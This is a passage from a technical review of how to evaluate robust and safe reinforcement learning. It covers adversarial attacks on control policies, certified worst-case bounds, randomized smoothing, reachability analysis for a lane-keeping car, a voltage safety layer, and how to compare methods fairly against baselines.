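RADAR's unsafe-step rate of 4.2% in the lane task estimates a lower bound on the highest rate that a permitted adversary could cause. Amiri's test adversary tries to lower return and raise cost at the same time. An adversary that tried only to lower return, or only to raise cost, could probably make that figure worse.

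### Gradient attacks

The cheapest adversaries use the policy network's own gradients. For a false sensor reading, the program calculates how a small change in each input would change the policy's action, and then how that would change an estimate Q̂ of the return still to come. A one-step attack moves every reading by the full permitted amount ε in the direction that lowers the estimate:

false reading = s − ε × sign(gradient of Q̂ with respect to the reading)

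*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps and moves the reading back inside the permitted range whenever it leaves. Some versions search for the reading that changes the action most, without using Q̂. This attack is called *maximal action difference*.

These attacks consider one time step at a time, but the largest immediate change may not lead to the lowest return. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid in which the best and worst routes both pass through the same cell and leave it to the right. The best route then leads to a reward of +1 and the worst to −1. An attack that always changes the policy's action prevents the move to the right, and so prevents the worst outcome.

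Letting the attacker skip some steps works in this example but not in a similar one where the attack can push the policy only in directions that miss the −1. Qiaoben and colleagues therefore first train a separate policy to get as little reward as possible, then search for false readings that make the victim imitate it.

Test results can also show that an attack is weak. An optimal adversary is free to do nothing, so the worst-case return can't exceed the nominal one. Yet when Oikarinen and colleagues used PGD to attack their robust policy on training levels of the video game CoinRun, its average score rose from 7.12 to 7.34 at the strongest setting. The increase is within sampling error, but they saw similar cases on other games and took them as a sign that this kind of attack is weak.

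### Adversaries trained against a frozen policy

Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a Markov decision process, so a stronger method is to train the adversary by reinforcement learning. The evaluator freezes the policy, and at each step the adversary chooses a disturbance and receives the negative of the policy's reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the adversary to minimize the policy's return over whole episodes, so it can let the policy do well at one step in order to cause a disaster later.

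*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, a theoretical model of false sensor readings. Zhang and colleagues turned the theory into a practical attack, now known as SA-RL, which requires the ability to run the policy but no access to its gradients.

In one of their examples, the policy is stored as a table, without a neural network, and finds the shortest way across a grid to a target. An adversary that can shift the observed position by one cell makes the policy walk into a trap repeatedly. The table contains the correct action for every cell, so better function approximation wouldn't help. On two simulated robots, an earlier strong attack reduced the policies' return to less than a tenth of normal, though it stayed positive. The trained adversary made the robots run backwards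 and earn a large negative return.

The same reasoning applies to errors in the action, such as the steering offset in the lane task. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that finding the best action adversary for a fixed policy also means solving another Markov decision process. Because training such an adversary takes a lot of computation, its method estimates the policy's worst value directly during training.

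For Amiri's lane task, an evaluator might not need to train an adversary. Amiri justifies the trained adversary by calling the exact worst case intractable for continuous systems, but this task has only three state variables and a single-number disturbance. A grid of 100 offsets, 100 headings and 20 speeds has 200,000 points. Working backwards through 200 steps and trying 21 disturbance values at each point takes 840 million one-step calculations, which an ordinary computer can handle. If the three variables describe the car completely, the result would be close to the true worst case, with some error from states between grid points.

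The voltage task has too many variables for a grid. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) proposed PA-AD, an attack for such cases. A trained network picks the harmful change in the action, and a gradient search finds the false readings that produce it. In the voltage task, the network would choose six numbers, one for each setpoint, instead of fourteen false readings.

### Robust against one attack, weak against another

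*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) shows how much the choice of adversary matters. The table gives average returns over 20 episodes for four policies that control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 111 observations. One policy was trained with SAC, the ordinary method, and the other three with versions of a robust method called VALT. The version marked "reduced" leaves the simulated adversary out of one part of training.

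| Attack | SAC | VALT-EPS | VALT-EPS, reduced | VALT-SOFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6,583 | 6,332 | 6,204 | 6,719 |
| Random noise | 996 | 5,129 | 6,327 | 6,552 |
| Maximal action difference | −27 | 5,019 | 6,296 | 5,287 |
| PGD on estimated value | −23 | 1,487 | 3,462 | 2,757 |
| Robust Sarsa | −106 | 3,356 | 1,538 | 3,088 |
| SA-RL, trained with SAC | −1,953 | 4,710 | 3,466 | 3,808 |
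| SA-RL, trained with PPO | −725 | 1,738 | 1,155 | 4,281 |
| PA-AD, trained with SAC | −1,047 | 4,944 | 4,724 | 5,152 |
| PA-AD, trained with PPO | −7 | 4,585 | 2,332 | 3,684 |
| Lowest | −1,953 | 1,487 | 1,155 | 2,757 |

The reduced version lost no return under random noise or maximal action difference, but a trained adversary cut its return by 81%, from 6,204 to 1,155. Its return under maximal action difference was the highest of the three robust policies, but its lowest return across all attacks was the lowest of the three. On that measure, its shortfall against VALT-SOFT exceeds sampling error, but its shortfall against VALT-EPS does not.

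PGD did more damage to VALT-EPS and VALT-SOFT than any trained adversary did. The algorithm that trains the adversary also matters. Against the reduced version, SA-RL trained with SAC left a return of 3,466, three times the return left by SA-RL trained with PPO.

Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in BankHeist, an Atari game. A policy trained with Oikarinen and colleagues' method scored 1,178 without an attack, 1,176 under PGD and 508 under PA-AD. Liang and colleagues' own policy scored 1,220, 1,214 and 754 in the same three conditions. Their method's advantage is slight under PGD and large under PA-AD. The PGD result needs some caution because their table gives another method exactly the same mean and standard deviation, which could be a copying error.

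### Larger searches for the strongest adversary

Recent evaluations train adversaries for each finished policy, as *UACER* (2025) does, or test many attacks and report the lowest result. The largest search, in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), covered 2,328 trained attackers for each policy, compared with 30 to 200 in earlier work. The paper found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one policy often produce a weak attacker against another. An evaluator who tunes the attacker on one method and reuses the settings on the others can therefore overestimate how robust the others are.

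Testing more adversaries can tighten the upper bound on worst-case return, but reporting the lowest of many averages biases the result downward. Suppose 2,328 attackers are equally strong and each average return has a standard error of 250, about the same as for the reduced VALT policy's lowest result. The lowest average would then be more than 850 below the true expected return by chance, so it would no longer be a reliable upper bound. Running the chosen attacker on new episodes and reporting only their mean corrects this bias, as it does for a policy chosen for its clean test.

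A policy trained against one kind of adversary may learn to resist that kind in particular. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* compares policies trained against SA-RL with policies trained against PA-AD. Each did better against the attacker it was trained against, although PA-AD training was more robust overall. Liang and colleagues observed that a two-legged robot trained against PA-AD learned to jump on one leg, which may have been a sign of overfitting to the attacker.

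Amiri retrains the test adversary from scratch, which prevents the policy from exploiting the weaknesses of one opponent. But the new adversary has the same architecture and objective as the one used to train RADAR, so a different type of attacker might find failures that neither found. A fair comparison of several methods also requires the same amount of adversary training against each.

### Certified action sets

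A proof has to cover every permitted disturbance, including those no search has tried. For false sensor readings, most proofs start by bounding the policy network's output. Given a range for each input, interval arithmetic calculates a range for every unit in the first layer, then uses each layer's ranges to calculate the next layer's, through to the output.

The ranges always contain the true outputs, but they can be too wide. Consider a network that computes

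output = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)

For any reading x between 0 and 1, the output is exactly 1. Interval arithmetic gives 1 to 2 for the first term and 0 to 1 for the second, so its range for the output is 0 to 2. This range is too wide because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same x. More elaborate methods track some of this dependence and give narrower ranges, but require more computation.

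When a policy picks from a short list of actions, the output ranges show which actions a false reading could cause. An action is possible if the upper limit of its score is at least as high as the lower limit of every other action's score. Oikarinen and colleagues' *Absolute Worst-Case Reward* (AWC) follows every sequence of possible actions and reports the lowest total reward.

AWC is a lower bound on the worst-case return if both the policy and the environment are deterministic. Its list of possible actions may include some that no attacker could cause, but it never omits one that an attacker could. In a random environment, the same sequence of actions can lead to different returns, so following each sequence once may miss a lower one.

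The calculation also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible actions at each of 80 steps, there are 2⁸⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁴. The *Greedy Worst-Case Reward* (GWC) avoids this growth by following a single sequence, but its estimate can be higher or lower than the true minimum.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with AWC on the Atari game Freeway, counting the episodes in which the policy was sure to score within the first 80 steps. The two measures agreed in every episode at three attack strengths, and in 37 of 40 episodes at two others. GWC was too optimistic in the other three episodes. This is encouraging, but a greedy calculation should do worst when an early mistake causes a delayed loss, and short episodes leave little time for that to happen.

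The results for complete games show how far apart an attack and an approximate lower limit can be. In each case, the attacker could change every pixel's brightness by one level out of 255.

| Game and policy | No attack | PGD | GWC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

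The A3C policy had ordinary training, while the other policies were trained to be robust. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the A3C policy wins every point under the PGD attack and loses every point when the test uses certified action sets. PGD may be too weak or the certified action sets too large, but these two scores aren't enough to tell which. In BankHeist, the two scores are nearly equal.

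The Freeway result supports a stronger conclusion than GWC alone would. The certification rate, the share of steps at which no permitted error can change the action, was 100% to the precision reported. If every action in an episode stays the same, the episode's worst-case return equals its nominal return. But a policy whose actions never change isn't necessarily the best one under attack. In the same game, RADIAL-DQN had a higher GWC (33.25) despite a slightly lower certification rate (99.8%).

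### Worst-attack values

Liang and colleagues' *worst-attack value* also starts from certified action sets, but it doesn't follow individual sequences. It satisfies the equation

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here A(s′) is the set of actions that a false reading could make the policy choose in the next state. The equation resembles Iyengar's recursion, except that the adversary chooses among the policy's possible actions rather than among transition probabilities. The equation averages over the next state, so it also works in random environments.

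With the exact sets A(s′), the solution is the policy's true worst-case discounted return. With the larger certified sets, the minimum is taken over more actions, so the solution is a lower bound on that return. In practice, Liang and colleagues train a second neural network to approximate the solution from recorded steps. This network can overestimate or underestimate the solution, so its output is not a proven bound and can't be used to certify a policy. On two simulated robots, the estimate rose and fell with the return under PA-AD, though on a different scale, which makes it useful for training a robust policy.

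Andam and colleagues avoid the second network by reweighting recorded episodes with importance sampling. They calculate how likely each recorded action would have been under an approximate worst-case attack, divide by its actual probability, and multiply these ratios to get the episode's weight. If each ratio is 0.9, a 200-step episode gets a weight below one in a billion. To keep training stable, they use shorter stretches of each episode and cap extreme weights. The resulting estimate of the worst case is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound.

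### Smoothing with random noise

Certified sets become loose in large networks. *Randomized smoothing* avoids analysing the network by adding random noise to its inputs. According to Liang et al., Kumar et al. and Wu et al. extended this technique from image classifiers to policies.

Suppose the controller adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every reading at every step, and keeps all limits with probability p when nobody attacks. An attacker who shifts the readings only moves the centre of the noise. Let B be the largest total shift over the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared shifts. The probability of an episode without a violation is then at least

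Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The bound holds even if the attacker reacts to earlier events in the episode. It needs no model of the system, but p has to come from tests. After 1,000 clean episodes with the noise on, p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives:

| B/σ | Guaranteed share of episodes without a violation |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 98.8% |
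| 1 | 96.0% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 40% |

The guarantee weakens as the attack gets longer because B covers the whole episode. In the voltage task, an L2 limit of 0.05 pu at each of 288 steps allows a total B of 0.85 pu. With noise of σ = 0.05 pu, B/σ is 17 and the guaranteed share is practically zero. Raising σ to 0.85 pu would lower the ratio to 1, but would make the readings too noisy to use for control. If the attacker can falsify only one step in a day, B is 0.05 pu, and noise of σ = 0.05 pu gives a guarantee of 96% if the policy still passes the 1,000 clean episodes.

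The certificate applies only to the policy with the noise switched on. Amiri reports that one baseline, a smoothing method, had a nominal return 12.7% below that of ordinary training in the lane task. Amiri describes the method's certificate as a radius within which the distribution of actions is stable. Such a certificate limits changes in the actions at each step, and deriving a limit on return or cost from it requires a further argument.

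### Reachability in the lane task

*Reachability analysis* calculates every state the system could reach under any permitted disturbance. If none of these states breaks a safety limit, no adversary can cause a violation. The calculation requires a model of the system.

A car with a wheelbase of 2.5 m drives at 10 metres per second. For small angles, each step of 0.05 seconds changes its offset y (in metres) and heading h (in radians) as follows:

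- new y = y + 0.5 × h
- new h = h + 0.2 × (steering + push)

The adversary chooses a push between −0.1 and 0.1 rad at each step. The car follows the steering rule from the earlier example, −0.1 × y − k × h, where k sets how strongly the car corrects its heading. The car starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead.

An obvious test is a constant push of 0.1 rad. With k = 0.3, the car swings out to 1.44 m and settles at 1 m. With k = 0.6, it swings out to 1.12 m. Both rules pass the test because the car never crosses the 1.5 m limit.

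Because this model is linear, the effects of separate pushes simply add up. The largest offset that any sequence of pushes can cause is therefore 0.1 times the sum of the absolute effects of a unit push at each earlier step. This gives exact limits for a 200-step drive:

| Heading correction k | Constant push | Any sequence of pushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.44 m | 2.55 m |
| 0.6 | 1.12 m | 1.26 m |

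With k = 0.3, an adversary that reverses its push every 1.6 seconds builds up a swing that takes the car well beyond the limit. With k = 0.6, no permitted sequence of pushes can move the car past 1.26 m, so the highest possible cost is zero.

A learned policy isn't linear, so the program has to work with sets of states. The simplest set is a box, with one range for the offset and another for the heading. At each step, the program calculates a range for the steering over the whole box, adds the range of pushes and encloses all the resulting states in a new box.

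A proof that uses boxes can fail even when the policy is safe, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. For the rule with k = 0.6, the method predicts offsets beyond 1.5 m after 22 steps, although the true offset never exceeds 1.26 m. This happens because a box includes combinations that can't occur, such as a large offset with a heading that points further outwards, and the resulting error grows with each step. Splitting the box into smaller ones or using shapes that link offset and heading reduces the error but takes more computation.

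The result also depends on the model. At 20 metres per second, the limit for k = 0.6 rises to about 1.3 m, which is still safe. A slippery road or a steering delay would need a new calculation. To cover a real car, the proof would have to include every speed, delay and tyre condition that might occur, and each addition enlarges the set of reachable states.

### Projecting actions onto safe voltages

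A controller can also enforce a proven limit while it runs. *SAVER* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) adds a safety layer between a learned policy and the inverters of a local electricity network. The policy proposes how much reactive power each inverter should inject. The layer then finds the nearest combination that keeps every predicted voltage within its limits.

The prediction uses a linear approximation of the power flow:

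v = v₀ + R p + X q

Here v is the list of bus voltages, v₀ is the voltage where the network connects to the main grid, and p and q are the active and reactive power injections at the buses. The matrices R and X depend on the lines. With q̂ as the policy's proposal, the layer solves

minimise ½‖q − q̂‖² over q, subject to: lower limit ≤ v₀ + R p + X q ≤ upper limit

Standard software solves this small convex problem quickly. In tests on a 13-bus network, the policy took 9 milliseconds alone and 19 with the layer, well within the six seconds between control actions.

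Chen and colleagues then checked the actions with the full, nonlinear power flow equations. Voltages were more than 5% from nominal in 10.82% of samples with the learned policy alone and in 0.01% with the safety layer. The layer used 19% more reactive power on average.

The remaining 0.01% is one or two of the 14,420 test samples, but it contradicts the paper's conclusion that the controller can always guarantee safe voltages. Chen and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation may have been inaccurate or that the available inverters couldn't correct the voltage. The test also covers about one day, at one sample every six seconds, so it contains little variety in weather and demand.

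The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Line losses are negligible and voltages stay close to nominal, so that the linear model is accurate.
- The operator knows R and X, or can estimate them well from past data.
- The measurements of p and v₀ are correct.
- Some permitted combination of inverter outputs satisfies every limit.

If an engineer can prove that the predicted voltages are never wrong by more than e, the layer can tighten each limit by e. The true voltages then stay within the original limits whenever the problem has a solution. With limits of 0.95 and 1.05 pu and an error of up to 0.005 pu, the layer would keep the predicted voltages between 0.955 and 1.045 pu. Chen and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

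An attack on the bus voltage readings would change the policy's proposal but not the safety check, because the check uses p and v₀, not those readings. A false value of v₀ would be much more dangerous. An error of 0.05 pu would shift every predicted voltage by the same amount, and tightening the limits to allow for it would leave 1.00 pu as the only allowed voltage. Amiri's wider range of 0.94 to 1.06 pu would shrink to 0.99 to 1.01 pu. Chen and colleagues' equations are for branching local networks, so Amiri's grid, where generator voltages are controlled, would need a different model.

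### Using both bounds

An upper bound U from an adversary and a lower bound L from a proof enclose the true worst case:

L ≤ V(π) ≤ U

The gap between the adversary's result and the proven bound combines the weakness of the adversary with the looseness of the proof. Under the constant push, the two steering rules look almost equally good, with returns of −201 for k = 0.3 and −187 for k = 0.6. The push that reverses every 1.6 seconds reduces the return for k = 0.3 to about −500. The reachability limits give lower bounds on the return, because a car that never goes beyond 1.26 m loses at most 1.26² units of reward per step.

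| Heading correction k | Proven lower bound on return | Return under the worst push tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | −1,300 | −500 |
| 0.6 | −319 | −187 |

The rule with k = 0.6 has the better worst case in this model because its lower bound is above the other rule's upper bound. When the ranges of two policies overlap, the bounds don't settle which policy has the better worst case, even if their returns under attack differ greatly.

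The same ranges can show whether a policy meets a requirement. If the worst-case return has to be at least −250, the rule with k = 0.3 fails, because a known attack pushes its return below that. The rule with k = 0.6 is undecided. An engineer could try to settle it by finding a stronger attack that makes it fail or a tighter proof that it passes. The present proof is loose because it assumes that the car spends the whole drive at its maximum offset, although it starts in the centre. The proof is already sufficient to show that the car never leaves its lane.

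The upper and lower bounds must refer to the same quantity, the same model and compatible disturbance sets. If the set grows, the upper bound remains valid because the attack is still permitted, but the lower bound may not hold because the proof didn't cover the new disturbances. If the set shrinks, the lower bound remains valid, but the upper bound may not hold because the attack may no longer be permitted.

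This matters for the two disturbance sets Amiri gives for the voltage task. An adversary that keeps the L2 norm of its shifts within 0.05 pu also keeps the shift in each reading within 0.05 pu, so its result is an upper bound for both sets. But a proof for the L2 limit would not cover an attacker who shifts all fourteen readings by 0.05 pu at once.

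## What a fair comparison with baselines requires

A *baseline* is an existing method that researchers run alongside their own to show what the new one adds. Its settings can decide the result. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained a simulated racing car with PPO-Lagrangian and added feedback from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, such as a description of a crash. They call an episode *catastrophic* if its total cost is more than four times the budget. In testing, 8.0% of episodes were catastrophic with their method, compared with 18.3% for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian under one group of settings and 2.5% under another. The new method therefore looks either 10.3 percentage points better or 5.5 points worse, depending on the baseline's settings.

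A fair comparison meets six conditions:

1. It compares return at the same level of safety.
2. It checks that the policies actually do the task.
3. It gives every method the same tuning effort, training and information.
4. It trains a new adversary against each policy, with equal effort.
5. It includes a well-tuned conventional controller.
6. It uses enough training runs, the same test conditions for all methods, and intervals on the differences.

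### Return at the same level of safety

A policy that ignores a limit can get a higher return than any policy that obeys it. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested five safe reinforcement learning methods on industrial planning problems, for which an optimisation solver can find the highest return possible within all the limits. In a power-system expansion task, that optimum is −267.7. DDPG-Lagrangian scored −19, but at a total cost of 689,140. In a compressor maintenance task, P3O also beat the optimum, with −1,188 against −1,222, at a cost of 752. Each method would rank first in its task if they were ranked by return alone.

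One way to compare methods fairly is to set a cost limit and compare return only among the policies that meet it, as Keswani and colleagues do. They scale return so that 0 is the lowest return in the recorded training data and 1 the highest, and they divide cost by the limit. Across nine simulated driving tasks, a method called COptiDICE had the highest average return (0.63), but its average cost was ten times the limit. Three methods met the limit on all nine tasks. Of these, FISOR had an average return of 0.36, Keswani and colleagues' own method 0.35 and CPQ −0.06.

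This rule is unreliable close to the limit. On one of the driving tasks, a method called LSPC had a return of 0.90 and a cost of 1.21, so it failed, and Keswani and colleagues' method came first with a return of 0.65 and a cost of 0.94. But LSPC's cost had a standard deviation of 0.51 across three training runs, which gives a standard error of about 0.3, so its true mean cost could be on either side of the limit.

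The cost limit also has to come from the task, not from the results. Ramanujam and colleagues consider every method whose cost is within 25 units of the lowest cost achieved, or within five times that cost, and then pick the one with the highest return. On a blending task, no method stayed within the limits, and the lowest cost was 190. This rule would still pick P3O, which had a cost of 270, because its return was 0.04 and the next best was 0.03.

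The choice of safety-cost limit can determine which method ranks first. In Ramanujam and colleagues' *unit commitment* task, the policy chooses which of five generators to run over 24 hours. P3O was the only method with no violations, so it ranks first if the limit is 0, but its operating expenses, which include penalties for unmet demand, were 2.8 times the optimum. TRPO-Lagrangian's expenses were only 11% above the optimum and its safety cost was 9.2, so it ranks first if the limit is 10.

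Plotting the whole return–cost curve shows whether the better method depends on the cost limit, and usually requires training each method under several limits. Suppose method M has a return of −60 at a mean cost of 5 and −45 at a mean cost of 20, while method N has returns of −80 and −35 at the same costs. M is better under the strict limit and N under the lenient one, but a comparison at a single limit would show only one of these results.

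Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy that takes a target return and a target cost as inputs, so they can test it at several cost limits without retraining. The curve should still show the cost the policy incurred, not the cost requested. Bai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the two, which gets looser as the requested combination of return and cost becomes rarer in the training data. A request for high return at low cost is most likely to miss its targets if the data contain few such episodes.

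### Matching on return instead

It is also possible to hold return fixed and compare safety. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, do this for CartPole, a small task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Their method learns from a deliberately cautious policy, so that training avoids unsafe states. The comparison takes three steps:

1. Every 100 training episodes, record the return and the largest pole angle for each method.
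2. Divide the range from the lowest to the highest return into bins.
3. Within each bin, average the largest pole angles separately for each method.

Lim and colleagues' method had smaller angles than the baselines in most bins, including the one at 500, the highest possible return. But in two of the six settings, it was so cautious that it performed poorly.

The procedure takes little extra computation because it reuses records from training, and it stops a method from looking safe just because its return is low. But the averages don't show how often a method reaches each bin. A method that reaches a return of 500 with one lucky policy is treated the same as a method that always reaches it. A paper that uses this comparison should therefore give the number of policies and training runs behind each average.

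CartPole also makes the lower bins hard to interpret. In the standard version, an episode ends before 500 steps only if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves the track. Every episode with a return of 300 is therefore a failure, and a small pole angle may only mean that the cart ran off the track with the pole upright. Only the bin at 500 compares successful episodes. None of the baselines was designed to limit safety violations, so the result is weak evidence of how the method compares with other safe reinforcement learning methods.

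Matching on return would be less useful in Amiri's lane task, because the reward is minus the squared lateral offset, so each step beyond 1.5 m lowers the return by at least 2.25 points. A drive with a return of −50 can contain at most 22 such steps. Fixing the return therefore also limits the number of these steps, and comparing return at equal cost is more informative.

### Methods that pursue different safety goals

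Some methods don't try to meet a cost budget. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) treats each violation as a chance that the episode ends there, so later rewards count for less. Its constraint is a minimum probability of survival.

Policies A and B from the earlier lane example have the same mean cost but different survival probabilities. If each unsafe step leaves a 90% chance of survival, then ignoring discounting, A survives 35% of drives and B survives 90%, because B's unsafe steps all fall in one drive out of ten. Milosevic and colleagues also construct a small example in which the survival probability stays fixed while the total cost grows without limit.

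The comparison should use the measure that fits the harm in the task, even if one of the methods was trained for a different target. Comparing mean costs would be unfair to a method trained for survival if the task required survival, and comparing survival probabilities would be unfair to PPO-Lagrangian if the task required staying within a cost budget.

### Policies that avoid harm by doing nothing

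Tetteh and Fleming's best result comes from the hardest setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with the densest traffic and the largest map. They trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy for 50 episodes. The share of catastrophic episodes fell from 31.6% with PPO-Lagrangian to 19.4% with their method. But in 28.6% of their method's episodes, compared with 5.2% of PPO-Lagrangian's, the car had no safety cost and a return below 20, which means it made almost no progress. Most of the new method's passive episodes came from two training runs.

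These shares are 143 of the new method's 500 episodes and 26 of the baseline's. Excluding those episodes gives catastrophe rates of 27.2% for the new method and 33.3% for the baseline, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 6. This correction is rough, because some of the passive cars might have driven safely if they had moved.

Return did not reveal the problem because, in this task, it measures almost the same thing as cost. Across all 36 MetaDrive training runs, mean return and mean cost had a correlation of −0.995. At each of the three difficulty levels, the method with the higher mean cost also had the lower return, by four to five points for each extra unit of cost.

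Tetteh and Fleming take the correlation as a sign that lower cost may reflect less movement. The correlation alone doesn't show this, since skilful driving would also combine low cost with high return, but it does show that return can't be used to tell skill from passivity here. A car that never moves presumably earns about 0, which is better than the average return of either method on the hardest setting (−468 and −653).

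Results were worse on the race track, where no car completed even the first of the seven stages in 1,000 test episodes from 20 training runs. Across six methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.978 with average distance travelled and 0.991 with average net progress. Much of this correlation comes from two methods that moved much more than the others. The other four travelled almost equally far, yet their mean costs differed by a factor of 2.5, so passivity doesn't explain every difference in cost.

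A useless policy can also meet a cost limit. In Keswani and colleagues' table, CPQ counts as safe on a task with a four-legged running robot, with a cost of 0 and a scaled return of −1.01. A scaled return below 0 is lower than that of the worst episode in the training data.

A direct measure of progress, such as the distance driven, the share of the route completed or the number of goals reached, reveals policies that avoid violations by doing very little. A paper can set a minimum for this measure just as it sets a maximum for cost. Violations per kilometre are also useful for driving, but the rate is undefined for a car that stays parked, so the table still has to include the distance.

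In Amiri's lane task, the policy controls only the steering and can't avoid departures by stopping. In the voltage task, the passive option is to leave every generator's target voltage at nominal. Running that option as a baseline takes almost no work and shows how much of the result comes from the grid itself. Doing nothing can be hard to beat. In the comparison on the 322-bus network, it had a higher controllable rate than one of the learned controllers.

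### Equal tuning, training and information

The two versions of PPO-Lagrangian on the race track differed in the number of passes over each batch of data (10 or 40), the starting value of the penalty on cost, and the random seeds. The version with the lower catastrophe rate used the same number of passes and starting penalty as the new method, so it is the fairer baseline, but Tetteh and Fleming trained it only twice. They conclude that the comparison is not reliable evidence about safety.

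*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) showed that network size, random seeds and even the choice of code library could substantially change the results of standard algorithms. Safe reinforcement learning adds further settings, such as the starting penalty and how fast it changes.

Current benchmark results may still partly reflect poor tuning. In Ramanujam and colleagues' grid storage task, where a policy schedules batteries and generators, the best learned policy was 67% more expensive than the optimum. The researchers suggest that poorly tuned cost parameters in the environment may partly explain the gap, and they call for automatic tuning of methods such as CPO. Until someone does that tuning, the gap can't be attributed to the algorithms alone.

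Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose the returns of both methods vary across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 10. If a researcher keeps the best of 20 settings for one method but tries only one setting for the other, the first will appear about 19 points better on average. Both methods should get the same number of trials and the same selection rule, such as the highest return within the cost limit. The final test should use new training seeds, because the winning trial's result was probably partly due to luck.

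Training length matters in a similar way. Milosevic and colleagues trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk. Their method came closest to a natural gait after 21 million training steps. An earlier method took 90 million to reach its best gait, which was about as natural. Comparing the two at 21 million steps would favour the new method, but their best results are about equal. Either comparison can be fair if the paper states which one it makes. For adversarial training, the step count should include the adversary's simulation steps, since a baseline could have used them to learn the task better.

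Information is harder to equalise. A method that uses the disturbance set during training has an advantage over one trained without disturbances. If a policy trained against an adversary's steering pushes of up to 0.1 rad beats one trained without pushes, the cause may be the adversary or just exposure to pushes. Training a third policy with random pushes of the same size would help distinguish these explanations. In the voltage task, every method also needs to use the same one of Amiri's two disturbance sets, because a policy trained for the larger set may be more cautious than the test requires.

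Even with equal information, researchers can credit the wrong part of their method. Tetteh and Fleming used the CLIP scores in two places, as a bonus on the reward and as a term in the rule that adjusts the penalty on cost. In 8,572 recorded updates, that term never exceeded 0.005, while the gap between cost and budget that it was meant to correct had a median of 15.2. Removing the term changed the final training cost from 40.2 to 40.7. Any benefit of the method must therefore come from the reward bonus. Comparing only the complete method with the baseline would not have shown this.

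### A new adversary for each policy

An adversary trained against one policy learns that policy's weaknesses. If the evaluator reuses it on another policy, that policy will usually look more robust than it is. Training a separate adversary against each finished policy removes this bias, provided that the evaluator puts the same effort into attacking each one.

Unequal effort can make one of two equally robust policies look much worse. Suppose the return under a newly trained adversary varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 10. The strongest of 5 adversaries brings the return about 12 points below the average attempt, and the strongest of 30 brings it about 20 points below. The policy that faces 30 adversaries therefore looks about 9 points worse only because it was attacked more times. Equal effort includes the search over the adversary's own settings, since the best settings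 differ from policy to policy.

The test should also include attacks that no method used in training. In the lane task, these could be a constant push, random pushes and a push that reverses at a fixed interval, all within 0.1 rad. The steering rule with weak heading correction in the previous section survived the constant push but failed under the reversing one. In the voltage task, an evaluator could shift all readings by the same amount, let them drift slowly or freeze them at an earlier value while the error stays within the permitted range. Results for a heavier car or a disconnected power line belong in a separate column because these changes lie outside the stated disturbance set.

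### Conventional controllers

Comparing learned policies only with one another can't show whether learning was worthwhile. Ramanujam and colleagues' solver provides an outside reference. The table compares the solver's optimum with the result of TRPO-Lagrangian, one of the two strongest learning methods overall.

| Task | Optimum | TRPO-Lagrangian, return | TRPO-Lagrangian, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
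| Power system expansion | −267.7 | −352 | 0 |
| Unit commitment | −197,258 | −218,334 | 9.19 |
| Grid storage | −54,173 | −90,266 | 0.02 |
| Inventory management | 11,266 | 7,198 | 0 |
| Blending | 1,800 | 0.03 | 190 |
| Production scheduling | 363.8 | −12.2 | 71 |

On the blending task, all five learning methods had returns close to 0. Comparing these returns with the optimum shows that none of the methods learned the task. If the table left out the optimum, readers would see only that the methods performed about equally.

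However, the solver's result is better understood as an upper limit on what any controller could achieve within the constraints, because these problems contain no randomness and the solver plans the whole period at once with an exact model. A fairer baseline would be *model predictive control*, which uses a model to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again with new measurements. It can use the same forecasts and measurements as the learned policy.

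Lane keeping can use an even simpler baseline. In the simplified car model of the previous section, a steering rule with two fixed numbers kept the car within 1.26 m of the centre under every permitted sequence of pushes. The policy trained with RADAR was beyond 1.5 m in 4.2% of steps under attack. These results aren't directly comparable, because Amiri's simulator may contain delays or other effects that the simple model lacks. But if the rule performed as well in Amiri's simulator, it would have no violations, and a learned policy could improve on it only by achieving a higher return.

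The conventional controller needs tuning as well. Halving its heading correction makes it unsafe, and almost any learned policy could look good against a baseline tuned that badly.

For voltage control, droop control is the natural baseline when each inverter measures only its own voltage. It outperformed every learned controller in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. When a central operator can see the whole network, the stronger baseline is *optimal power flow*, which calculates the cheapest generator or inverter settings that satisfy the power flow equations and the voltage limits. Optimal power flow depends on the same readings as a learned policy, so the test adversary should falsify its inputs too.

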